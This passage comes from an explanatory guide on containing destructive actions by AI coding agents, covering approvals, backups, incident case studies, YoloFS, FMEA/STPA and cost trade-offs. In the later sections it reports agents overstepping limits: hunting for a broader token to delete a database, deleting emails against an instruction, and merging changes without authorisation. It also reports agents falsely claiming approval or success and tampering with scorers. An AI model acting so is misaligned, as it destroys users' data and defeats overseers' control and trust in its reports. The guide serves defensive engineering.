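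The best place for the check is usually the system that would carry out the action. In the Prisma case, a prompt from the harness would have shown only the harmless-looking command, but a check at the database could have reported that 22 tables were about to be emptied. At PocketOS, a confirmation at Railway would have applied to anyone who used the token, not just to commands that went through Cursor, as a prompt in Cursor would have.

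The agent must not be able to answer the approval request itself, as Crane asked of Railway. The provider could send the request to the developer's phone or require approval from a colleague with a separate account. A second person is most useful for the few changes that could stop the business. Amazon chose peer review for production access after the Kiro interruption. The colleague who approves a change should see its planned effects directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.

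Harnesses can combine an automated checker with a few human approvals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a user's explicit "ask" and "deny" rules before its classifier, so a developer can leave routine commands to the classifier and still get a prompt before a production release. If the developer refuses such a request, it is safer to also withdraw the permission behind it, so that the agent cannot reach the same result with a different command.

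## What makes a destructive action recoverable?

A destructive action is recoverable if a good copy of the data survives it, somebody notices the loss before that copy expires, and the team can restore the data soon enough for it to be useful. Teams often don't find out whether their backups meet these conditions until they need to restore from them.

### Protection against failures nobody predicted

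Last night's backup of the orders table is equally useful whether an agent misread a request, a disk failed, or two correct programs interacted badly, whereas most preventive controls work only against actions that somebody anticipated.

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published a postmortem after wiping its own database. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) argues for concentrating on recovery, partly because a safer version of the delete command would have prevented one kind of accident, but not disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

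A destructive action is harder to recover from if its cause can also reach the backup, or if the damage is slow. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes a study of 19 data recoveries. The most common losses that users could see came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest to repair were small, gradual losses that nobody discovered until weeks or months after the bug went live. By then the recent backups contain the damage too, so the team has to find an older copy and merge it with everything that has changed since.

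### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment to which a team can restore its data, and any newer data is lost. The recovery time is how long the service is unavailable. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* tells organisations to set targets for both before anything goes wrong.

Suppose the online shop takes 60 orders an hour, day and night, and backs up its database at 2 a.m. At 4 p.m. an agent deletes the orders table. Staff notice at 4:30 and finish restoring the backup at 7:30. The shop loses 14 hours of records, or 840 orders. It also misses the 210 orders it would have taken during the three and a half hours it was closed.

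Improving one figure may not improve the other. With hourly backups, the shop would lose at most 60 recorded orders, but restoring a backup would take just as long. A standby database that can immediately take over shortens the recovery time when a server breaks, but it doesn't help if it has copied the deletion.

According to Google, copying a change to a second database typically takes seconds, while exporting the whole database to a file might take 40 minutes and backing up the underlying file system might take hours. The slower copies survive more kinds of failure, but they contain older data and probably take as long to load as they took to make.

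### What each method covers

Each of the usual methods protects against some failures and leaves others open.

| Method | Failure it covers | Failure it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, where a second database copies every change | A server breaks | A mistaken deletion, which the second database copies faithfully |
| The 3-2-1 rule | A disk fails or a building burns down | One login can delete every copy |
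| Copies that nobody can alter | An agent or intruder tries to delete the backup | The data was already damaged when the system copied it |
| Separate credentials for backups | An agent misuses a production token | Somebody misuses the backup account |
| Soft delete | Somebody notices a deletion within the holding period | Somebody notices too late, or a program overwrites the data instead of deleting it |
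| Version control | An agent makes a bad edit to a tracked file | The file was never tracked, or the agent deletes the history |
| Restore tests | A backup has stopped working | The backup breaks after the latest test |

The 3-2-1 rule calls for three copies of anything important, on two types of storage, with one copy off-site. Ruggiero and Heckathorn's *Data Backup Options* credits the rule to Peter Krogh's 2009 book for photographers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still recommends it to small businesses in *Back Up Business Data*.

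James L (2019) pointed out in *Offline backups in an online world*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the rule does not require any copy to be offline. A photographer's spare hard drive in another building is usually unplugged, but one command may be enough to delete a cloud copy. Raja Iyer makes a similar argument about coding agents in *When the Assistant Deleted the Safety Net*, an article in the disaster recovery trade journal DRJ. Iyer recommends keeping the backup in a different cloud account with different credentials, not just in a different folder.

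NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* recommends that the storage service refuse every request to change or delete a backup until a date set in advance, even if the request comes from an administrator. The company should arrange any exception with the provider through a separate channel. The guidance is about criminals who destroy backups before demanding a ransom, but the same restriction would stop an agent that had found an administrator's token from deleting them.

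An intact backup is useless if nobody can open it. The NCSC warns that an attacker could delete every account with access to the backup, or the key that decrypts it, and suggests keeping a copy of the key on paper in a safe. It also recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead of keeping a fixed number. If a service keeps only the latest ten, ten backups of a damaged database in quick succession will replace the last good one. A faulty job running in a loop could do this by accident.

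Soft delete marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices, all much longer than Railway's 48 hours. It says that people report or detect most of its data problems within 60 days. Soft delete also needs an alarm. It would not help if an agent set every price in the shop to zero, because the old prices would be overwritten, not deleted.

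According to Google, the most damaging sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing system well. Google therefore recommends building soft delete into the storage service, so that new code cannot easily bypass soft delete the way Railway's old API did.

Version control, usually Git, keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Zhong and colleagues note that it misses files outside the project and any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It also misses uncommitted work, meaning changes that nobody has saved to the history. An agent can also delete the history, as in the Windows case, so a team needs a copy on another machine where the agent cannot overwrite it.

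### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab.com ran on a primary database and a secondary that copied it. On the evening of 31 January 2017, heavy load made the copying fail. Some of the load came from spam, and some from a job deleting a GitLab employee's account and data because a troll had reported the employee for abuse.

To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder and copy the primary's data into it. The copying tool produced no output and seemed to hang. It was waiting for the primary, which was normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's manual clearly explained this. At about 11:30 p.m. UTC an engineer decided to empty the folder again and ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first notice about the incident.

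The engineers then looked for a copy to restore.

| Possible source | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| The secondary database | They had already wiped it to restart the copying |
| Daily exports to Amazon's S3 storage | The storage was empty |
| The cloud provider's disk snapshots | GitLab had never switched them on for its database servers |
| The daily snapshot for staging | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |
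| An extra snapshot for staging | It worked, and was about six hours old |

The daily exports had failed because they ran on an old version of the export program that could not read GitLab's newer database. The program chose its version by looking for a database folder on the server where it ran, and defaulted to the old version because that server had none. Each failure triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected it for lacking the required authentication.

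The extra snapshot existed by chance. An engineer wanted fresh data in staging for a database test, so they made a copy at 5:20 p.m. instead of waiting for the next automatic one. That copy reduced the loss from almost a day of data to about six hours. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. Code repositories survived because GitLab stored them separately.

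Restoring the snapshot took about 18 hours, mostly because staging ran on cheap, slow disks. GitLab had chosen those disks for testing and had not expected to rebuild the live service from them.

These four failures were related. GitLab had made nobody responsible for testing restores, so a broken export could go unnoticed. It had left disk snapshots off partly because it assumed its other backups were sufficient, much as Sagan feared would happen with extra guards. Afterwards GitLab began taking hourly snapshots, started work on automatic restore tests and planned to make one person responsible for keeping data safe. It also planned to show engineers more clearly on screen which server they were using.

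### How often to test a restore

A message that a backup has finished does not show that anyone can restore it. Google recommends testing the whole restore process continuously and automatically, including whether the backup is empty, whether there are enough machines to load it and how long loading takes. The test should load the data into a database separate from the live one.

Google benefited from this practice in February 2011, when Gmail lost a significant amount of user data despite many other safeguards. Engineers restored the data from tape. They had rehearsed this many times, so they could estimate how long it would take, and they recovered more than 99% of the data within that time.

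The right frequency depends on how often backups break and how often the team needs them. The developer whose agents run 100 risky commands a day can expect an average of 2.5 harmful deletions a year. Suppose the backup also breaks without warning once a year on average, and stays broken until a restore test reveals the fault. If the deletions and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one deletion in a year while the backup is broken is as follows:

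| Time between restore tests | Chance of an unrecoverable deletion in a year |
|---|---|
| One year | 44% |
| One month | 9% |
| One week | 2% |

The real risk is higher if one event can cause both problems, for example if the agent that deletes the table has also changed the backup settings.

### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, ran many of its systems on Google Cloud. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up part of this service and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the tool then gave the service a one-year term, which nobody knew it would do. When the year ended, the service was automatically deleted. Google's system would have sent a warning first if UniSuper had requested the deletion, but it sent none for this one.

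UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google that it had kept duplicates in "two geographies" and that the deletion removed both. According to Google's later account, the deleted service was in two zones of a single region, so the copies may have been closer together than the statement suggests. Greater distance would not have protected them, because both belonged to the subscription that expired.

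UniSuper also had backups with another provider, which it said minimised data loss and greatly helped the restoration. According to Google Cloud, backups in its own storage service in the same region were also important in the recovery, although news reports often credited only the other provider's. The Google backups survived because the deletion did not affect that service. A second provider still gives wider protection, for instance against a mistake that closes a customer's whole Google account.

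UniSuper was much better prepared than GitLab, but its online services were still down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. Teams had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with their network and security settings, before members could use the restored data. A restore test that loads only the database would not measure how long the rest of the recovery takes.

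### Holding an agent's changes for review

Backups restore data after a change has taken effect. YoloFS, the experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, delays the change instead. It works as a layer between the agent and the computer's real files:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS saves any new or changed files separately and leaves the originals alone, but shows the agent the files as if the changes were real.
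2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list shows damage, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Nobody can undo a read, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing some reads. If a program tries to open a private key in the user's home folder, for example, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user a request that names the file. The user doesn't have to work out what a long command will do.

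In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the damage as normal, but the original files were intact because nobody had committed the changes.

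Those three cases are a reason for caution about the final review. In one, a script copied the source code to staging and then deleted the original folder, and the agent took the deletion to be part of the release. A busy developer might accept the same explanation, but the experiment did not test human reviewers. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A list of several thousand changes could be as tiring to read as a long series of approval prompts.

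The extra protection did not hinder simple work. On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user only when a command has to run outside it.

YoloFS protects only files on the machine where the agent works, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent's command from reaching Railway and deleting the volume. The YoloFS paper suggests that databases and other services could also show the effects of an action, let people reverse it, and ask for approval before any action that can't be reversed.

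### What no backup undoes

A backup restores a system's own data, but it cannot change what has happened outside the system. If an agent publishes a password, the team can replace it, but anyone who used the old one keeps whatever they copied. An email sent to 10,000 customers stays in their inboxes. Refunding a mistaken payment does not undo any overdraft the payment caused.

Recovery also can't give users back the time they went without service. Google describes an email provider whose users had no access to their mail for more than a week. The provider announced that the data was gone, then said several days later that it could recover it. By then the users had made other arrangements. UniSuper's members and PocketOS's customers also lost days or hours of service.

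Restoring old data can also cause trouble outside the system, as it did with PocketOS's billing. GitLab normally removed webhooks, which are automatic messages that tell other programs when something happens, from its staging copy so that tests would not send real messages. When that copy became the live database, GitLab had to recover the webhooks separately. It also moved its record numbers forward by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse the numbers of lost ones.

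For effects like these, a team must rely on prevention, limits or delay. A program could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or hold payments and send them together at the end of the day. As with soft delete, the delay helps only if a person or an automatic check looks for mistakes before it ends.

### Cost and the duty to erase

Faster recovery costs more. NIST contrasts cheap tape backups with a complete second system that is always ready, and recommends balancing the cost of recovery against the cost of being out of service. The same reasoning applies to the recovery point. If each lost order costs the shop $20 to reconstruct or refund, a deletion at a random time would cost an average of $14,400 with nightly backups and $600 with hourly ones.

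The developer who runs ten risky commands a day can expect one harmful deletion every four years, so hourly backups would save about $3,450 a year. If agents run 100 such commands a day, the saving rises to about $34,500 a year. A team that adopts agents may therefore need to back up more often.

Keeping more copies for longer can also conflict with privacy law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board of European data protection regulators, examines how organisations handle erasure requests. It identified problems with deleting data from backups as one of seven main challenges, according to MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026).

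Regulators differ on how quickly erased data must be removed from backups. The UK ICO's *Right to erasure* guidance allows erased data to remain in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, provided that the organisation puts it "beyond use" and tells the person what will happen. Poland's regulator is stricter. In a November 2025 bulletin quoted in ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, it wrote that organisations must also delete the data from backups and should choose backup systems that make this possible.

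Erasing one customer's data is hardest in backups that nobody can alter, because the protection that stops an agent from deleting the whole backup also stops the company from removing a single customer's records. A fixed expiry date limits how long those records remain, but after that date the company can no longer use the backup to repair a loss. The company also needs to keep a list of recent erasures outside the backup. Otherwise, restoring yesterday's copy would bring back any customer data erased since then.

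Another option is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. This makes every copy of the records unreadable at once, including copies that nobody can alter. But an agent that deleted the wrong key would make another customer's records unreadable, so the keys need their own backups and deletion rules.

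## How can a team find and close the failure modes it has left unguarded?

A team can find its unguarded failure modes by listing what could go wrong at each step, writing down the control that deals with it, and testing whether that control works. Closing every gap would take too much work, so the team also has to decide which ones matter enough to close.

### Listing the ways each part can fail

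Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for military systems in the late 1950s, and carmakers and hospitals later adopted it. People who know different parts of the system work through it together:

1. They draw the process from start to finish.
2. For each step, they list the ways it can fail and the likely causes.
3. They write down the effect of each failure.
4. They write down the controls that already exist.
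5. They rank the failures and decide what to change, starting at the top.

Suppose a coding agent runs a script called `reset_db` before each round of tests to empty the test database and refill it with sample data. The usual way to rank the script's possible failures is to score each from 1 to 10 for severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect in time (D), then multiply the three scores.

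| How the command can fail | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A settings file holds the production database's address | The script deletes all customer records | Nightly backup | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| The sample data is out of date | The tests miss a bug | A developer reads the fix | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| The script stops halfway | The tests fail and the agent runs it again | Error message | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

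By this score, losing every customer record is no more urgent than missing a bug. The score multiplies ratings that are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, so many serious problems tie with trivial ones. Small changes of opinion also affect the score too much. Raising the first row's occurrence from 2 to 3 increases its score from 160 to 240.

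Wheeler suggests ranking failure modes by severity first, then using occurrence and detection to break ties. The car industry has moved in the same direction. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from the German carmakers' association, says that a joint handbook with its American counterpart replaced the multiplied score with an "action priority". This priority gives most weight to severity, according to Quality Digest. Ranking strictly by severity can also go wrong, because it would put a meteorite hitting the data centre above a weekly loss of test data.

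An FMEA ranks only the failures that its team lists. In 2009 two teams in an English hospital trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the results with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. Although the numbers are small, the teams had overlooked an ordinary error.

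A software team can reduce this risk by first studying other people's accidents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI and lists four typical causes of unsafe actions by an agent: unclear procedures, excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action. At least three of the four contributed to the PocketOS deletion.

### When the command works as intended

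FMEA usually starts from a part that fails, so it can miss accidents in which every part does its job. Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, their sensors falsely signalled touchdown. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

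In STPA, a team first decides which losses it wants to avoid. It then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, which commands go out and what information comes back. For each command, the team works out the circumstances in which it would be unsafe and writes a rule for each one.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe. Applied to `reset_db`, they might produce this table:

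| Type of unsafe command | Example | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent tests a fix on leftover data, and a faulty fix passes | Every round of tests starts with fresh sample data |
| Given when it causes harm | The agent resets staging while a colleague is showing it to a customer | The script does not run while anyone else is connected |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent resets the database before saving the record that triggers the bug | The agent saves that record first |
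| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The harness ends the script after two minutes, leaving half the tables empty | The script either finishes or puts the old data back |

In the second and third rows, the script has no bug, the address is right and the agent has permission. An FMEA could easily miss both failure modes. The first row covers omissions, the kind of error the hospital teams overlooked.

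STPA also covers the information a controller receives. Google describes an internal program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service if the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and, as designed, calculated a cut from it. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system sent no notification, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, that deletion happened in a similar way.

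Google reports that analysing one of its complex systems takes weeks of an engineer's time and that its analyses have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios, but it does not say how many would otherwise have caused an outage. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) says that one of the workshop's instructors has applied STPA and a related method to dozens of Google's systems. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost, but they are promoting their own method. STPA considers only the worst case, so it can produce a long list of scenarios without showing which are likely. A small team could limit the analysis to the few commands that can destroy something.

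Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They start with the people the agent affects, list what each person values, and treat the loss of any of these things as something to prevent. In their example, a user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, so there has to be a rule for using them together that keeps anything private to the user out of emails.

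A separate program would check each action against such rules. It would block some actions, require others, let safe ones through and ask the user about the rest. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a mathematical model, where the program stopped every leak they had defined. They had not yet built it for real agents. The program would also depend on correct labels, so it could not protect a private appointment that somebody had wrongly marked as public.

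### Drills and deliberate faults

A finished list records which controls the team believes it has. Drills and deliberate faults show whether they work.

A restore drill should include using the restored data. AWS's *Perform periodic recovery of the data to verify backup integrity and processes* lists restoring a backup without querying it as a common mistake. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends writing down the steps and training people to follow them. Ideally, the person doing the drill did not write the instructions. Such a drill might have exposed the gap in GitLab's instructions for its copying tool.

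Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system responds. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) says chaos engineering extends this practice to live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies chaos engineering to agents, traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures on purpose. A team could leave a fake production token in a configuration file and check whether the agent tries to use it, or log in with the agent's account and try to delete an empty table made for the test.

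Tests that only switch services off can miss failures in which a service returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test that altered the responses agents received from their tools. It put five combinations of model and harness through twelve kinds of fault, ten times per fault. On average, they passed 92% of the tests in which a tool did not run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. A plausible wrong answer comes without an error message to alert the agent. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

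### Two dropped tables and no incident

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The position paper *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, August 2026) describes one at an unnamed organisation. Three developers on the same team had turned off their agents' approval prompts because routine confirmations interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` commands on production systems.

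Both commands deleted temporary tables that the developers had just created and planned to rebuild, so the organisation lost no data. A review found that the actions were authorised and harmless, and they did not count as security incidents under the organisation's rules.

That decision was reasonable for the two commands, but it left the underlying gap open because no control distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the deletion. Turning off approvals might be acceptable on a machine that cannot reach production, and access to production is less dangerous if something else checks deletions. Nothing else checked them here, and the gap would remain until somebody changed one of the settings, however many alerts the security team closed.

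Salomon and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for this kind of gap. The record stays open until the team narrows the access, adds a check, or names a person who accepts the risk until a set date. In this case they recommend read-only access to production by default, wider access only when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before any change to production tables. The team should then test every affected machine again. A lack of further `DROP TABLE` alerts would prove little, because the same access could cause different damage next time.

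All three work for Bluebear Security, which sells protection for coding agents, and the organisation's records are confidential. The account cannot show how common such gaps are. It is also an unusual near miss because the agents did what the developers wanted, so it shows what the agents could reach but not how often they make mistakes.

Near misses can reveal a problem much sooner than accidents do. Suppose 1 in 20 deletions from the wrong database destroys something someone needs. A team that has one harmful deletion every four years would have about five wrong deletions a year, nearly all harmless. If it records them, it will probably learn about the problem within months.

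### A worked example

This company and all its figures are invented. It has six employees and sells booking software to hairdressers. Its coding agents fix bugs in its repository and can reach a staging database, which contains real customers' details. They run on the developers' laptops under the developers' own accounts, and the laptops also hold a production token. The agents complete 20 tasks each working day, or 5,000 a year.

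The team lists six failure modes and the controls it already has.

| Failure mode | Prevent | Limit | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the production database | None | None | Nightly backup in the same cloud account |
| An agent empties staging while others are using it | None | Staging is separate from production | A script reloads the data |
| An agent overwrites a shared branch | None | None | Colleagues' copies, if they are recent |
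| An agent deletes files that are not yet in Git | None | None | None |
| A faulty fix damages bookings after release | Tests and code review | None | Nightly backup, without the day's new bookings |
| An agent posts customer details in a public bug report | None | None | None |

The team leaves its instruction "never touch production" out of the table because the instruction cannot stop a command. Twelve of the 18 cells are empty, but not all of them need filling. For example, if an agent empties staging, a developer can reload it in half an hour.

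The two rows with no controls are unguarded. The first row has a backup, but the token that can delete the database can also delete the backup. The team therefore adds a control to prevent deletion and moves a copy of the backup elsewhere.

To estimate the benefit, the team multiplies the average number of events a year by the average loss from each. Both inputs are still guesses, but multiplying them is valid, unlike multiplying the ratings in an FMEA score, because two events are twice as many as one and $1,000 is twice as much as $500.

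| Failure mode | Added control | Yearly loss before | Yearly loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deleted | The token moves to the deployment pipeline; a backup copy goes to a second cloud account, with monthly restore drills | 0.1 × $559,000 = $55,900 | 0.005 × $153,280 = $766 |
| Staging emptied | Each agent gets its own test database | 2 × $300 = $600 | 0.1 × $300 = $30 |
| Branch overwritten | The Git server rejects overwrites | 1 × $500 = $500 | 0.05 × $500 = $25 |
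| Files outside Git deleted | Each agent works on its own copy of the project in a sandbox | 2 × $1,000 = $2,000 | 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 |
| Faulty fix released | New versions go to a few customers first | 1 × $8,000 = $8,000 | 1 × $2,000 = $2,000 |
| Customer details posted | Staging uses invented customers | 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000 | 0.0025 × $100,000 = $250 |
| Total | | $72,000 | $3,171 |

The calculation assumes that each new preventive control stops 19 in 20 of the mistakes it covers, and that releasing a fix to a few customers first cuts the loss from a faulty one by three quarters. Deleting production costs $20,000 if the backup works and $1 million, the value of the whole company, if it doesn't.

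Before the changes, half of all production deletions also destroy the backup, and a tenth of the surviving backups fail to restore. The share of deletions that nobody can reverse is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

After the changes, the backup breaks once a year on average and stays broken until the next monthly drill, so it is unusable about 4% of the time. The two layers also still share one cause. In a tenth of the deletions that get past the new controls, the agent uses an administrator's saved login, which opens both cloud accounts. The share that nobody can reverse is now

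0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136

The yearly chance of permanently losing the database falls from 5.4% to 0.07%. Replacing the login shared by both accounts would lower it to 0.02%, while keeping that login and running weekly drills would lower it only to about 0.05%, so the login is the better thing to fix next.

Faulty fixes cause the largest remaining loss, $2,000 a year. The agent needs permission to write fixes, so narrowing its access cannot remove this risk.

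The total is much less certain than it looks, because production deletions account for more than three quarters of the original loss and nobody has measured how often they happen at companies like this one. Even if they were ten times rarer, the new controls would still save about $19,000 a year, so a large error in the guessed frequency would probably not change the decision.

The estimate also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or permissions change, because earlier results may no longer apply.

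### When to stop adding controls

The simplest rule, already applied to approvals, is to add a control if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Bennett (2018) treats such trade-offs as inevitable in *Tradeoffs in Resiliency*, a talk about five years of data recovery work at Google. If the booking company's new controls cost $6,000 a year in staff time, they are clearly worth it.

Next, the company considers locking its backups so that even an administrator cannot delete them for 30 days. This would remove the shared cause and reduce the expected loss by another $470 a year. If the lock costs $600 a year, the company should not buy it under the rule.

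The rule works well for emptied test databases, where losses are small and average out over time. It works much less well for a loss that would end the company. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain $1,000 bill, but the company could pay the bill and carry on, whereas losing $1 million would close it before better luck in later years could make up the loss. The $1 million also leaves out the harm to the hairdressers, who would lose their bookings.

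Pan and colleagues use the same basic formula, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average of past losses can therefore mislead in the same way a clean record can.

For ruinous losses, a team can instead set a limit on the probability and find the cheapest way to stay below it. Suppose the company's owners accept at most a 1% chance of losing the database for good over ten years. With the new controls the chance is about 0.7%, so they can do without the lock. If they later use agents for ten times as many tasks, the chance rises to 6.6%. Adding the lock would reduce it to 2%, and adding weekly restore drills as well would reduce it to 0.5%. The owners have to judge for themselves whether 1% is the right limit, but they can calculate when they have exceeded it.

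Google's engineers go further and write that some losses, including data loss and privacy breaches, have an "error budget" (the amount of failure a team allows a service in a given period) of zero. No set of controls can guarantee zero losses, so the idea is more useful as a reason to search for dangerous conditions, such as a pending cut that nobody has heard about, before they cause an accident.

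A control's drawbacks also include the delay it causes, which people may avoid by switching it off. The three developers in the near miss had done this. Suppose an approval prompt stops 90% of mistaken deletions, but half the developers disable it. If the mistakes are spread evenly across all the developers, the prompt stops only 45%. A restriction that stops 70% without interrupting anyone would protect the team better.

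Most of the controls the booking company added don't require a developer to respond during a task. A team that needs a slow control should check regularly whether it is still on. If people keep disabling it, making it faster may improve safety more than adding another layer.

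## Should the effort go into better models or better controls?

A team that uses coding agents should usually work on its controls first, because it can restrict an access token's permissions today but can only choose among models that other companies make. Better models matter most for mistakes that permission limits can't block.

### The case for controls first

The argument has three premises:

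1. Anyone or anything with enough access will sometimes make a mistake.
2. The damage from a mistake depends on that access.
3. People can limit the access in advance.

If all three are true, a team should limit what an actor can reach instead of looking for one that never errs. The programmer Ibrahim Diallo makes a similar argument in *AI didn't delete your database, you did*, an essay about the PocketOS deletion. In 2010 Diallo tried to remove a duplicate folder from a company's shared code, but edited the wrong command and deleted the main copy. A colleague reversed the deletion, and Diallo's next task was to automate the release process so that nobody had to type those commands again. Diallo compares the API command that deleted PocketOS's database to a self-destruct button on a car's dashboard, and says there is no point in asking a toddler why they pressed it, even though adults have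 every reason not to.

Everyone makes mistakes, but error rates and workloads differ. Diallo writes that if the AI hadn't sent the command, "someone else eventually would have". A developer typing commands by hand might take years to send it, while agents running ten times as many commands might take months, leaving a company much less time to find and fix the dangerous command.

An agent's access limits the damage it can do, but it may have more access than anyone meant to give it. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, the PocketOS agent had a limited token, then searched for a less restricted one and found it, and the same thing had recently happened to one of the commentator's clients. Within the limit set by access, the quality of the model still affects how much damage is done. Two agents with permission to change prices could do equal damage at worst, but one may enter ten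 times as many wrong prices as the other.

The case for better controls is weakest where it assumes that people can limit access in advance. In Noyan's tests, the models that chose permissions withheld a necessary one on 11% to 21% of tasks. Diallo's remedy also depends on "competent developers", whom many buyers of these tools don't have.

Diallo put some of the blame on the wrong company. He asked Crane why PocketOS had an API command that could delete its whole database, but a reader pointed out below the essay that the command belonged to Railway.

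### The case against blaming the customer

Crane blamed the vendors for advertising safeguards that customers then rely on. One of Diallo's readers agreed that the vendors had made false promises and were at fault. Another replied that Railway had described its backups in its documentation as a newer feature still under development, and that its terms gave no guarantee against data loss. Many customers never read the fine print, so it does little to prevent an accident. But a company that holds other businesses' bookings should keep its own copy of them, whatever its provider advertises.

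A better argument for Crane's side is that agents get past precautions that were adequate for people. O'Reilly's commentator thought a person making the same mistakes would have made them much more slowly and might have noticed part way through. A person who lacks a permission also usually asks for it, while an agent may look for a way around the restriction.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, also in about 2%. Some agents merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception, but it covers only known cases and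 so gives no rate. A control that relies on the agent's own account of its work fails when the agent behaves this way.

Vendors also sell agents to people who cannot contain them. Somebody who has never written code can build an app on Replit, but is unlikely to know how to restrict a database account. Experts can lose control of agents too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta, who had told it to wait for approval. The director thought the agent had lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation.

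These are good reasons to make vendors responsible for safe defaults, but they don't show that a better model would be safer than a restricted account. In the email case, permission to read but not delete would have been enough.

### How much do models differ?

Models vary widely in how often they cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

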